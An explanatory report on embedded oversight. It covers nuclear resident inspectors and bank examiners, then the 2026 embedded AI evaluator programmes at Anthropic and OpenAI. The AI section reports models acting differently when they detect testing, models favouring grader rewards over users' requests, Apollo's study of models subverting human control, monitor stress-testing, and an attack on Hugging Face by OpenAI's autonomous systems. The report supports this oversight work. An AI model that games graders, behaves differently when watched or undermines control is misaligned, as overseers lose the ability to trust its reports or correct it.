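Bank supervisors are often good at spotting problems. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that supervisors' ratings anticipated most failures within the coming year. Some banks alternated between federal examiners and more lenient state ones. Those that happened to get the stricter examiners early in the financial crisis admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, nearly double the usual rate, because supervisors closed them instead of letting them struggle on. Those that failed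 did so about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. The stricter treatment also reduced lending during a recession, but the findings show how much can depend on what supervisors do about a problem they already know about.

Three well-documented failures broke down at different steps.

### Davis-Besse: seen but not understood

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. For years, cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded the lid, eating through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's pressure at that spot, and it was not designed to do so.

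GAO reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors knew about boric acid deposits on the reactor lid and about air monitors clogged with boric acid. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, plant staff had shown a resident a photograph of rust-coloured deposits. But the residents did not know that such deposits could signal a serious problem, so they did not fully pass on what they had seen to NRC colleagues, some of whom might have recognized the danger.

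Inspection staffing was also thin. The NRC's own task force found that the site had only one resident for about a year from late 1998. Regional managers thought of Davis-Besse as a good performer and were busy with troubled plants elsewhere. The photograph came after that period, so a second inspector during that year might not have caught the leak. The residents needed someone who knew about corrosion more than they needed another inspector. Davis-Besse is the most worrying precedent for the NRC's 2026 reforms, under which residents are taking on some of the specialists' work.

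The later steps failed too. In 2001, after cracked nozzles were found at another plant, NRC headquarters asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC did this largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The company had also misled the NRC about how well it had inspected the lid. The resident inspectors could have done little about the delay because the decision was not theirs. The NRC later rated the failure red, its most serious rating.

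### JPMorgan: the questions came late

In 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase that invested the bank's spare deposits lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders were in London, and the OCC already had about 65 examiners at the bank.

A Senate subcommittee that investigated the loss found that JPMorgan had left the unit's results out of routine reports and had not told the OCC how fast the unit's positions were growing. But it also found that the examiners had missed warning signs. The unit broke its risk limits more than 300 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank's reports to the OCC showed breaches. In January the bank told examiners that a new model would cut the unit's measured risk by nearly half, and they did not question it. The OCC also didn't notice when some monthly reports stopped arriving.

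The examiners had made a useful request in 2010, when they told the unit to document its investment decisions better. The unit's head objected strongly, and the examiners failed to follow up. They began asking about the trades in April 2012, after newspapers had written about them. The bank replied with combined figures and general reassurance, which the examiners accepted at first.

The New York Fed, which like the OCC had a team at the bank, might have found the problem first. According to the Fed's inspector general, it planned examinations of the unit in 2008 and 2010 but carried out neither, and did not discuss the risks behind those plans with the OCC.

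Banking Exchange doubted that the examiners had been compromised and blamed the growing complexity of the business and a shortage of examiners who understood risk models. That reasonably explains why they missed what was wrong with the new model. It is less convincing for the rest, because it takes no special training to notice that a report has stopped coming or to ask why a unit keeps breaking its limits. The OCC had the right to request the missing data at any time, but having 65 people at the bank did not ensure that one of them would ask for it.

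### Silicon Valley Bank: written down, not fixed

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as its peers, according to the review that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published that April. Several concerned the bank's ability to survive a rush of withdrawals. Fed supervisors lowered their rating of its management in 2022 and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but they had not finished it when the bank failed.

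Barr's review faulted the supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses as it grew and for doing too little once they had found them. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that, before the turmoil of 2023, ratings across the holding companies the Fed supervises had become more lenient than their model predicted.

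Delay is less dangerous at most banks. Correia and colleagues found that supervisors usually close a failing bank in an orderly way, and that a depositor run very rarely forces the decision. The Fed's staff may have been working at a pace that had been adequate for decades. Silicon Valley Bank had a dedicated team, though it was much smaller than JPMorgan's. More examiners in the building would probably have added to the list of problems, but it is hard to see how they would have helped.

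### Keystone: a fraud that examiners caught

Failures are better documented than successes because legislators and inspectors general investigate them. Most successes are also undramatic. For example, a resident inspector gets a valve repaired, and the repair gets a paragraph in a quarterly report.

The First National Bank of Keystone, in a small West Virginia town, is an exception. In the 1990s it reported extraordinary profits from buying and repackaging home loans, and by 1999 it claimed about $1.1 billion in assets. OCC examiners working at the bank that summer did not rely on its records and instead asked the outside companies that collected the loan payments how much they were handling for Keystone. The examiners found that about $515 million of the loans on the bank's books did not belong to it.

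The OCC closed the bank on 1 September 1999. Two of its senior executives were later convicted of obstructing the examination, during which bank records were buried on a ranch. The examiners understood the loan collectors' answer and reported it, and the agency then acted quickly. But the closure still came late, after the OCC had criticized the bank for years, and the failure cost the insurance fund hundreds of millions of dollars.

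The Keystone examiners visited the bank rather than being permanently stationed there. They had to be persistent because the bank's managers were hostile and obstructive, but they exposed the fraud by asking someone outside the bank a question, the kind that examiners at the largest banks seldom ask.

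## Which safeguards keep long-stationed inspectors independent?

The oldest safeguard is to move inspectors to another site before they settle in. The NRC has changed its rotation limit, the longest time a resident may stay at one plant, five times. Money and recruitment explain most of the changes, and the agency does not appear to have based any of them on a measurement of inspectors' objectivity.

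| Period | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1981 | 3 years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981–1984 | 5 years | Trouble keeping residents, and no sign that they had lost objectivity |
| 1984–1988 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988–1998 | 5 years | A fresh look at each plant, and experience brought back to NRC offices |
| 1998–2025 | 7 years | Budget |
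| Since September 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

### What it costs to move an inspector

The early limits were largely unenforced. By 1983 the NRC had not forced any resident to move because it feared that many would resign, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*. The agency estimated that the average resident would lose about $7,700 on a move, since federal allowances did not cover costs such as title insurance and some of the fees on a new mortgage. It asked Congress for permission to pay more, which would have cost an extra $280,000 to $800,000 a year, but Congress did not agree.

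When the NRC began ordering travelling inspectors to live near plants, 17 percent of its reactor inspectors left within a year, up from 3.5 percent the year before, and each replacement needed 18 to 24 months of training. In the early 1980s the NRC told Congress that its regional managers feared losing resident inspectors to the industry because of the expense of relocating. If they were right, requiring residents to move in order to keep them independent of the industry could have pushed some of them into working for it.

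Rotation also wastes what inspectors have learned. A resident who needs one to two years to learn a plant spends 20 to 40 percent of a five-year posting doing so, but only 10 to 20 percent of a ten-year one. Some residents told GAO that after a couple of years, isolated faults they had noted early on began to form patterns, which led them to deeper problems. The NRC now limits this benefit by telling managers, in its manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025), to make sure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues.

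GAO concluded that the NRC should encourage resident inspectors to relocate but not require it, and in January 1984 the NRC dropped its limit on how long they could stay at one plant. Four years later it restored a five-year limit.

### From five years to ten

Callan's 1997 staff paper defended the five-year limit partly by arguing that a newcomer sees a plant with a fresh "set of eyes". According to the paper, the NRC also would not normally move residents within three years of their last relocation, so that they had time to use what they had learned. But the Commission had already decided to suspend the five-year limit for two years to save $1.75 million. The budget papers suggested treating the suspension as a pilot that could show whether longer stays were appropriate.

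Without waiting for the pilot's result, the NRC (1998) set a seven-year maximum for new postings in August 1998, less than a year after it began planning the pilot. It cited "the realities of the budget situation". The agency later raised the minimum stay to four years.

In 2024 the NRC began allowing repeat postings at the same plant, even without a job elsewhere in between, and exceptions to the seven-year limit. One inspector had served as a resident at a plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then become a resident at the same company's plant next door. After a complaint, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the posting broke no rule, because managers had weighed the factors in the new guidance before approving it. It also found that the guidance contradicted the agency's objectivity chapter, which still set a flat seven-year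 limit. The NRC resolved the conflict by deleting that limit from the chapter and keeping the more flexible guidance.

In September 2025 the Commission raised the limit to ten years because it was still struggling to fill resident posts. Commissioner Hanson, who voted for the change, blamed part of the difficulty on making residents move at least every seven years (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). The Commission also told the staff to let residents work from home full time for up to three years at the end of a posting, to spare them an unnecessary move. An inspector could therefore live near the same plant for 13 years, though they would not be inspecting it that whole time.

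The NRC staff's *Benchmarking* paper compares its resident inspector programme with those of other federal agencies. Most of the Energy Department's facility representatives stay at one site for their whole career. The board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites dropped its tour limit in 2022. The Agriculture Department has no limit for its 6,500 food inspectors, although most change jobs after about four years. The navy limits its criminal investigators' tours to two to four years, but it does so to help staff difficult overseas posts. None of these agencies was worried about objectivity, so the NRC stands out in limiting tours for that reason. However, the paper reports what the other agencies believed, and none of them seems to have tested it.

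The longer limit may change less than either side expects. In fiscal 1997, 22 percent of residents left the programme. If that rate had continued, only about one in six would have stayed seven years, and one in twelve ten years. Raising the limit helps recruitment mainly if the prospect of a forced move deters people from applying, which is plausible for anyone with a house or children at school.

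### Rotation at the banks

The OCC normally moves the examiner-in-charge of a large bank after five years, and the European Central Bank appoints the coordinators of its supervisory teams for three to five years. Rotation is easier for examiners whose banks are close together than for nuclear residents, whose next plant may be several states away. Mark Richardson, for example, moved from leading the OCC's Citibank team to leading its JPMorgan team after 17 months, and both banks have their headquarters in New York.

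However, changing the leader leaves the rest of the team in place. The New York Fed supervisor who saw capture "set in" within three weeks may have been describing an attitude that newcomers pick up from colleagues. If so, rotating individuals would do little to prevent it. Moving the whole team at once might help, but it would also lose the team's knowledge of the bank.

### Rules of conduct

The NRC defines objectivity as acting without bias, "free from both partiality and antagonism" towards the licensee. Managers must watch for patterns of behaviour and record a judgment of each inspector's objectivity in the annual review. They consider, for instance, whether the inspector checks the licensee's statements, gives a balanced account of the plant and backs findings with facts.

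Some of the criteria measure agreement with the agency rather than objectivity. An early version of the chapter, which GAO reprinted in 1983, counted it as a good sign if an inspector supported management's final decisions and broadly agreed with regional managers about how serious an event was. The current version still includes whether inspectors stick to the agency's positions and avoid "personal interpretations and opinions". The NRC has a reason for this, since a resident who invents requirements treats the licensee unfairly. But an inspector who is right when the region is wrong looks less objective by this standard, and Carmen Segarra would probably have scored badly on it at the New York Fed.

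Resident inspectors usually live in the towns around their plants. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they must tell managers about any existing relationship with plant staff or contractors. Avoiding such activities is hard for a family in a small town where the plant is a big employer, and the agency has few ways to check whether inspectors do.

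Gifts and shares are easier to police. GAO described a travelling inspector, not a resident, who accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee. The NRC suspended him for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting that plant. A federal regulation, 5 CFR 5801.102, forbids certain NRC employees to own securities in companies on a list the agency publishes each year. In about a year, 11 employees reported that they had broken it. In the cases it has finished, the inspector general found no evidence that they had worked substantially on matters involving those companies, and the NRC made them sell. All 11 cases were self-reported, so the number is weak evidence of how many others own such shares.

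Rules for inspectors also don't cover industry's contacts with senior managers. In August 2019 NRC managers met industry representatives privately and discussed the agency's tests of high-energy arc faults, violent electrical failures that can start fires. The representatives objected to the test procedures and asked the NRC to stop. A manager agreed and halted the tests that day, although agency policy permits such private meetings only for general discussion. The NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, and the inspector general put the cost of repeating the work at about $377,000. Rotation limits and rules about neighbours would not have prevented this meeting, because the people involved were senior executives, not resident inspectors.

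### The one-year bar

Bank examiners face a stricter rule about their next job. Since December 2005, federal law has barred a senior examiner from accepting pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank he or she supervised, or from its parent company, for one year after leaving the regulator. The rule applies to examiners who had lead responsibility for the bank for at least two of their last twelve months in government. Violators risk a fine of up to $250,000, a ban of up to five years from the industry, or both.

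Congress passed the law after the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington left the agency for a senior job at the bank. Senate investigators found that Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money.

The bar would have stopped the Riggs examiner, but it doesn't cover the specialists and junior examiners who make up most of a team, and it doesn't stop a lead examiner from joining a different bank. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs, was free to go to GE Capital. The career studies found little sign that regulators win jobs by being lenient, so the rule probably guards against one of the lesser dangers. It also restricts examiners little, since those who want to work in banking have many other employers to choose from.

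The NRC's objectivity chapter contains no such restriction for residents. General federal law stops former officials from representing a company before the government on specific matters they handled, but it does not stop them from working for the company.

### Second opinions

NRC supervisors are supposed to talk to residents several times a week, watch each of them at work at least once a year, and tour the plant during site visits. They also ask plant managers how NRC inspectors are behaving. Their answers can expose a resident who is unfair, but a licensee has no reason to complain about one who is too lenient.

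Residents must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. One resident told GAO that this helps because inspectors have to judge things like whether a plant is clean enough, and "how 'clean' is 'clean'?" is hard to answer for someone who sees only one plant. GAO had proposed temporary postings of about two weeks, monthly supervisor visits to every site, and a new supervisor every three years. Under the NRC's current, less demanding rules, a supervisor is expected to visit one of his or her sites each quarter.

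The agency tracks "resident inspector objectivity through diverse experience", which presumably reflects this time at other sites. In 2025 the measure was red, the worst rating. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, attributes the rating to the government shutdown in the last quarter and expects the measure to recover. That is reasonable if many residents had left their week away until the end of the year. Still, the NRC missed its target for this safeguard in the same year that it lengthened postings.

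The second resident at each site is another check. From 1988, the NRC assigned each site one more resident than it had reactors. *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (Travers, 1999), from the agency's top staff official, proposed fewer residents at sites with several reactors but kept two at single-reactor sites, partly so that each resident would have a knowledgeable person to discuss problems with. A colleague who knows the plant is well placed to notice if a resident has started making excuses for it. But the two share an office and deal with the same managers, so both may gradually lose their independence.

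Specialist teams from the regional office don't have that problem, but their inspections are becoming less frequent. The NRC will now send a team every three years, with two fewer inspectors, to check how licensees fix their own problems. It expects that having fewer regional inspections will reduce its travel and staffing needs. When the staff recommended ten-year postings in 2025, they concluded that the agency had enough safeguards to detect any loss of objectivity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). They reached that conclusion before the Commission approved these cuts, so it is worth reexamining.

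Bank regulators get second opinions in other ways. A committee from across the Federal Reserve sets the ratings of the largest firms, and reviews of several firms at once can show that one team has been holding its bank to a lower standard than other teams do. The European Central Bank goes further by assigning long on-site inspections to a separate team with its own leader. These arrangements make it harder for one friendly examiner to protect a bank, but they can also weaken a tough finding, as Beim saw at the New York Fed.

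### When the inspector is tougher than the boss

Rotation and outside reviewers are meant to catch inspectors who have become too lenient. Inspectors also need a way to bypass superiors who have the same problem.

NRC employees can use a formal process for "differing professional opinions" or complain to the agency's inspector general. One complaint alleged that a supervisor had suppressed violations inspectors had found at nuclear plants, but the inspector general's office did not substantiate it. The supervisor and at least one inspector had sometimes disagreed, but in some cases the supervisor later accepted the inspector's view or acted on it. The NRC had sent one of the disputed violations to the licensee as an "observation" rather than a violation. The licensee still had not resolved it when the investigation ended, but the investigators saw no safety concern in it.

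Handling dissent takes staff time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, wants the NRC to limit the resources it devotes to each disagreement according to the issue's importance for safety. That is sensible when both sides agree on how important the issue is, but they often disagree about that.

The agency also asks departing residents to fill in an anonymous survey. One reason for leaving they can select, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024), is that management promotes industry over adequate safety. If many residents selected it, their answers would be better evidence of capture than most of what is available, because they knew the plants and no longer had to please the managers who supervised them there.

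### Empty posts

These safeguards don't help at a plant where the resident's job is vacant. The NRC's worst documented staffing problems came in the 1990s. The share of residents leaving the programme each year rose from 11 percent in fiscal 1994 to 22 percent in fiscal 1997, and most American sites lost at least one. Ten senior residents left the agency altogether in 1997, more than in the previous three years combined. Callan reported that recent vacancy notices had drawn almost no applicants from inside the NRC. Trainees often went to a site within six months of being hired and finished qualifying there.

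Davis-Besse was down to one resident inspector soon afterwards. The NRC acknowledged in its *IRRS United States 2010 Question and Response Report* (2010) that turnover had again left its inspectors less experienced. The agency's coverage rule aims to ensure that no site goes more than three working days in a row without an inspector. A temporary replacement can satisfy that rule without knowing the plant, so the NRC sensibly counts the post as vacant until a permanent resident arrives.

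Seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, which Aird describes as better than in earlier years. An office with two residents would fall below 90 percent if its posts were empty for a combined total of more than about ten weeks during the year. The programme had 119 residents at 57 locations in late 2024. The NRC gave a figure of about 150 two years earlier, though the two counts may not cover the same posts.

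Recruitment could easily get harder. The NRC has been shrinking, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had hired only 59 people in 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The Commission has opened resident posts to people with a background in the physical sciences as well as to engineers. Keeping an experienced resident for an eighth year is clearly better than leaving the post empty. The case for allowing ten years depends on those being the alternatives, so it would weaken if the NRC found it easier to hire.

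### Moving the examiners out

Bank regulators can also keep the team but move it out of the bank's offices, as an international review of the OCC recommended in 2013. The review team included people from Australia, Canada and Singapore, which supervise banks mainly from the regulator's own offices. Those countries' banks had come through the financial crisis fairly well, although the countries also have far fewer large banks to supervise.

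The OCC followed only part of the advice. Gould's limits of September 2026 go further in the same direction, but he wants to narrow supervision, whereas the reviewers wanted to make it more independent.

Moving examiners out of the bank's building should weaken their social ties with its staff, because they would no longer share a lift and a canteen. It would not affect any hope they have of a job at the bank, and it could make them more dependent on the bank for information, since they would have fewer chances to hear something that managers had not prepared. Studies found that banks took more risk when their regulator's office moved away, but those studies covered travelling examiners, not residents.

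### Nuclear plants without residents

When GAO asked in 1983, France, Germany and Japan regulated nuclear plants without American-style resident inspectors, though Japan has since introduced them. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years, never required them to move, and had identified no potential cases of lost objectivity. That is mildly reassuring about long postings, but the Canadian regulator was reporting on itself.

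*NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade group, calls the United States unique in requiring at least two full-time residents at every operating plant. Given Canada's practice, the claim seems to depend on the word "requiring".

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives each site a named inspector who works from the regulator's own offices and visits regularly, with specialists joining as needed. The regulator partly makes up for this reduced presence by generally requiring operators to get its consent before restarting a reactor after a periodic maintenance shutdown. It can therefore insist on seeing inspection results while the reactor is still off. British plants have a good safety record, but there are few of them and most differ in design from American ones, so it is unclear from the record whether resident inspectors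 would have improved it.

The NRC would lose most of its surprise inspections if it gave up resident inspectors. In 2010 it announced every inspection by its regional staff in advance, but residents could observe a job without notice. It also expected at least 50 hours of inspection at a site between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Visiting inspectors could do some of the unannounced and night inspections if the NRC changed its practice and paid for their travel, but they could not reach the control room within minutes of an accident or know whether a puddle under a pump was there last week.

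## What access have AI companies given to embedded evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier AI companies, meaning they build some of the world's most capable AI models. Both have long let outside researchers test what their models can do and look for weaknesses in their safeguards. One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, studies whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions.

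Until 2026, evaluators mostly worked from outside the companies. By late November, METR had a team inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organizations. The terms differ between the two companies and from one METR project at Anthropic to the next.

### Why testing the finished model came to seem too little

An outside evaluator sends a model tasks over the internet and studies its responses. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find the upper limit of the model's abilities quickly. The model did too well for the tasks to show that limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.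 This put METR in much the same position as a bank regulator who relies on the bank's own reports.

Testing just before release can also come too late, because a company can use a new model on its own systems before releasing it. METR argued this in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The risks of autonomous AI drew much wider attention in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated the attack, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about it that September.

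Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The two organizations also studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and the model learns to do what scores well. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader rewarded over what users had asked for.

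Someone who sees only the finished model will struggle to tell whether it behaves well in general or has learned what graders score highly. The training data, the grader's scores and earlier versions of the model would help answer that, but they are all inside the company. Apollo has argued that external testing has little value without embedded evaluators.

AI companies treat this material as some of their most valuable property and are reluctant to let it leave their offices. Bank examiners may have to visit a bank to read its most sensitive data for the same reason. Working on-site matters mainly because it lets evaluators see material that the company is reluctant to send them.

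METR had already gained some access by reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models and by stress-testing both companies' systems for monitoring AI agents. The reviews could have some influence. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February 2026 report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the second. But a reviewer starts from what the company chose to write about, and may never learn what it left out.

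### The pledges of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He also proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators such as METR. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intended) during and after training.

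Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. A company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, and outsiders who can see the training process could help it find out. He committed Anthropic to the step immediately, whatever other companies did.

He also cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place "supervisors" among a bank's employees, though the OCC announced limits that same month on the days its examiners spend at banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and rejects the comparison, partly because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

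Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

Both companies also made a commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the Accord pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge, as Anthropic describes it, is much looser than the two chief executives' promises, because a company could keep it by partnering with an evaluator who never entered the building. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

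### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. It gave the six-person team company computers and a place to work. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The federal rule on resident inspectors similarly compares their access to that of regular plant employees.

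METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, because some information could help people who want to do harm and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training methods and computing power. Evaluators can look at this material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions, though Anthropic redacts what they write for similar reasons. This works only if the public trusts the evaluators' judgment and the evaluators can explain enough of their reasoning to earn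 that trust.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

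### METR's three sets of terms

METR published several pieces of work on Anthropic in the weeks after the announcement, but not all of them came out of the new arrangement.

On 20 October METR published a short review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they had agreed to the review before the new terms existed. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or stop its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

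On 5 November METR published two longer pieces about AI speeding up Anthropic's research. It had seen far more material for these, including a private version of the risk report and a great deal of other internal data. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

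The terms announced on 15 October are better for METR than either of these. They rule out a veto and allow redaction only of certain kinds of information. METR had started work on the November pieces two months before the announcement, which may explain why the older and broader redaction right still applied to them.

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it, while it made heavy use of its narrower rights over the November work. This is most likely because the October reviewers had seen little worth hiding. Evaluators with deeper access collect more evidence that the company will not want published, so conflicts over redaction will probably become more common as access improves.

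### What METR found

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI within the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

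The evaluators wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. Anthropic tracks this as a risk because progress could outpace safety measures if models do more and more of the work of building their successors. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

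The estimate depends heavily on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Different analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or because its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. All these results are above 1, so the evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled.

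METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. It was less sure of this estimate, and thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

In the companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

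Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

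Anthropic's public wording was defensible, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. But the public report would have left readers more confident than the company was that the speed-up had stayed below two, and only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

### What the public could not see

METR says it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they might help other AI developers move faster.

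METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to write because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but outside experts cannot check because they cannot see it.

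In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators simply to certify that a company is safe. She says most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for testing them. She thinks evaluators should investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

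Publishing the evidence would let companies learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. It would also bring in scientists who do not profit from faster development. And it would let outsiders judge the evaluators, which should make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra accepts that companies will have to protect some of their intellectual property.

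The November assessment fell well short of her standard, through no obvious fault of METR's. The subject made this likely, because evidence about why a company is improving its models so quickly is largely evidence about how to do it. Anthropic has a fair argument that publishing such evidence could speed up a race it says it wants to slow. That argument should carry much less weight when evaluators study whether a model deceives people or whether the company's safeguards work. If Anthropic redacts that kind of work as heavily, commercial secrecy will be a more likely explanation than safety.

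### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It calls the evaluators "assessors". Depending on the question they are studying, assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Each of the four organizations has its own subject.

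Apollo's team is studying whether models try to undermine the ways people control them, which Apollo calls subversion. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

METR intends to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It will have access to checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can change them as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second project, which would test the monitors.

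Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is looking at how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. The lab will see the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of the agreements.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right. The work may be useful, but it is different from checking on the company for the public.

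The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the agreements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
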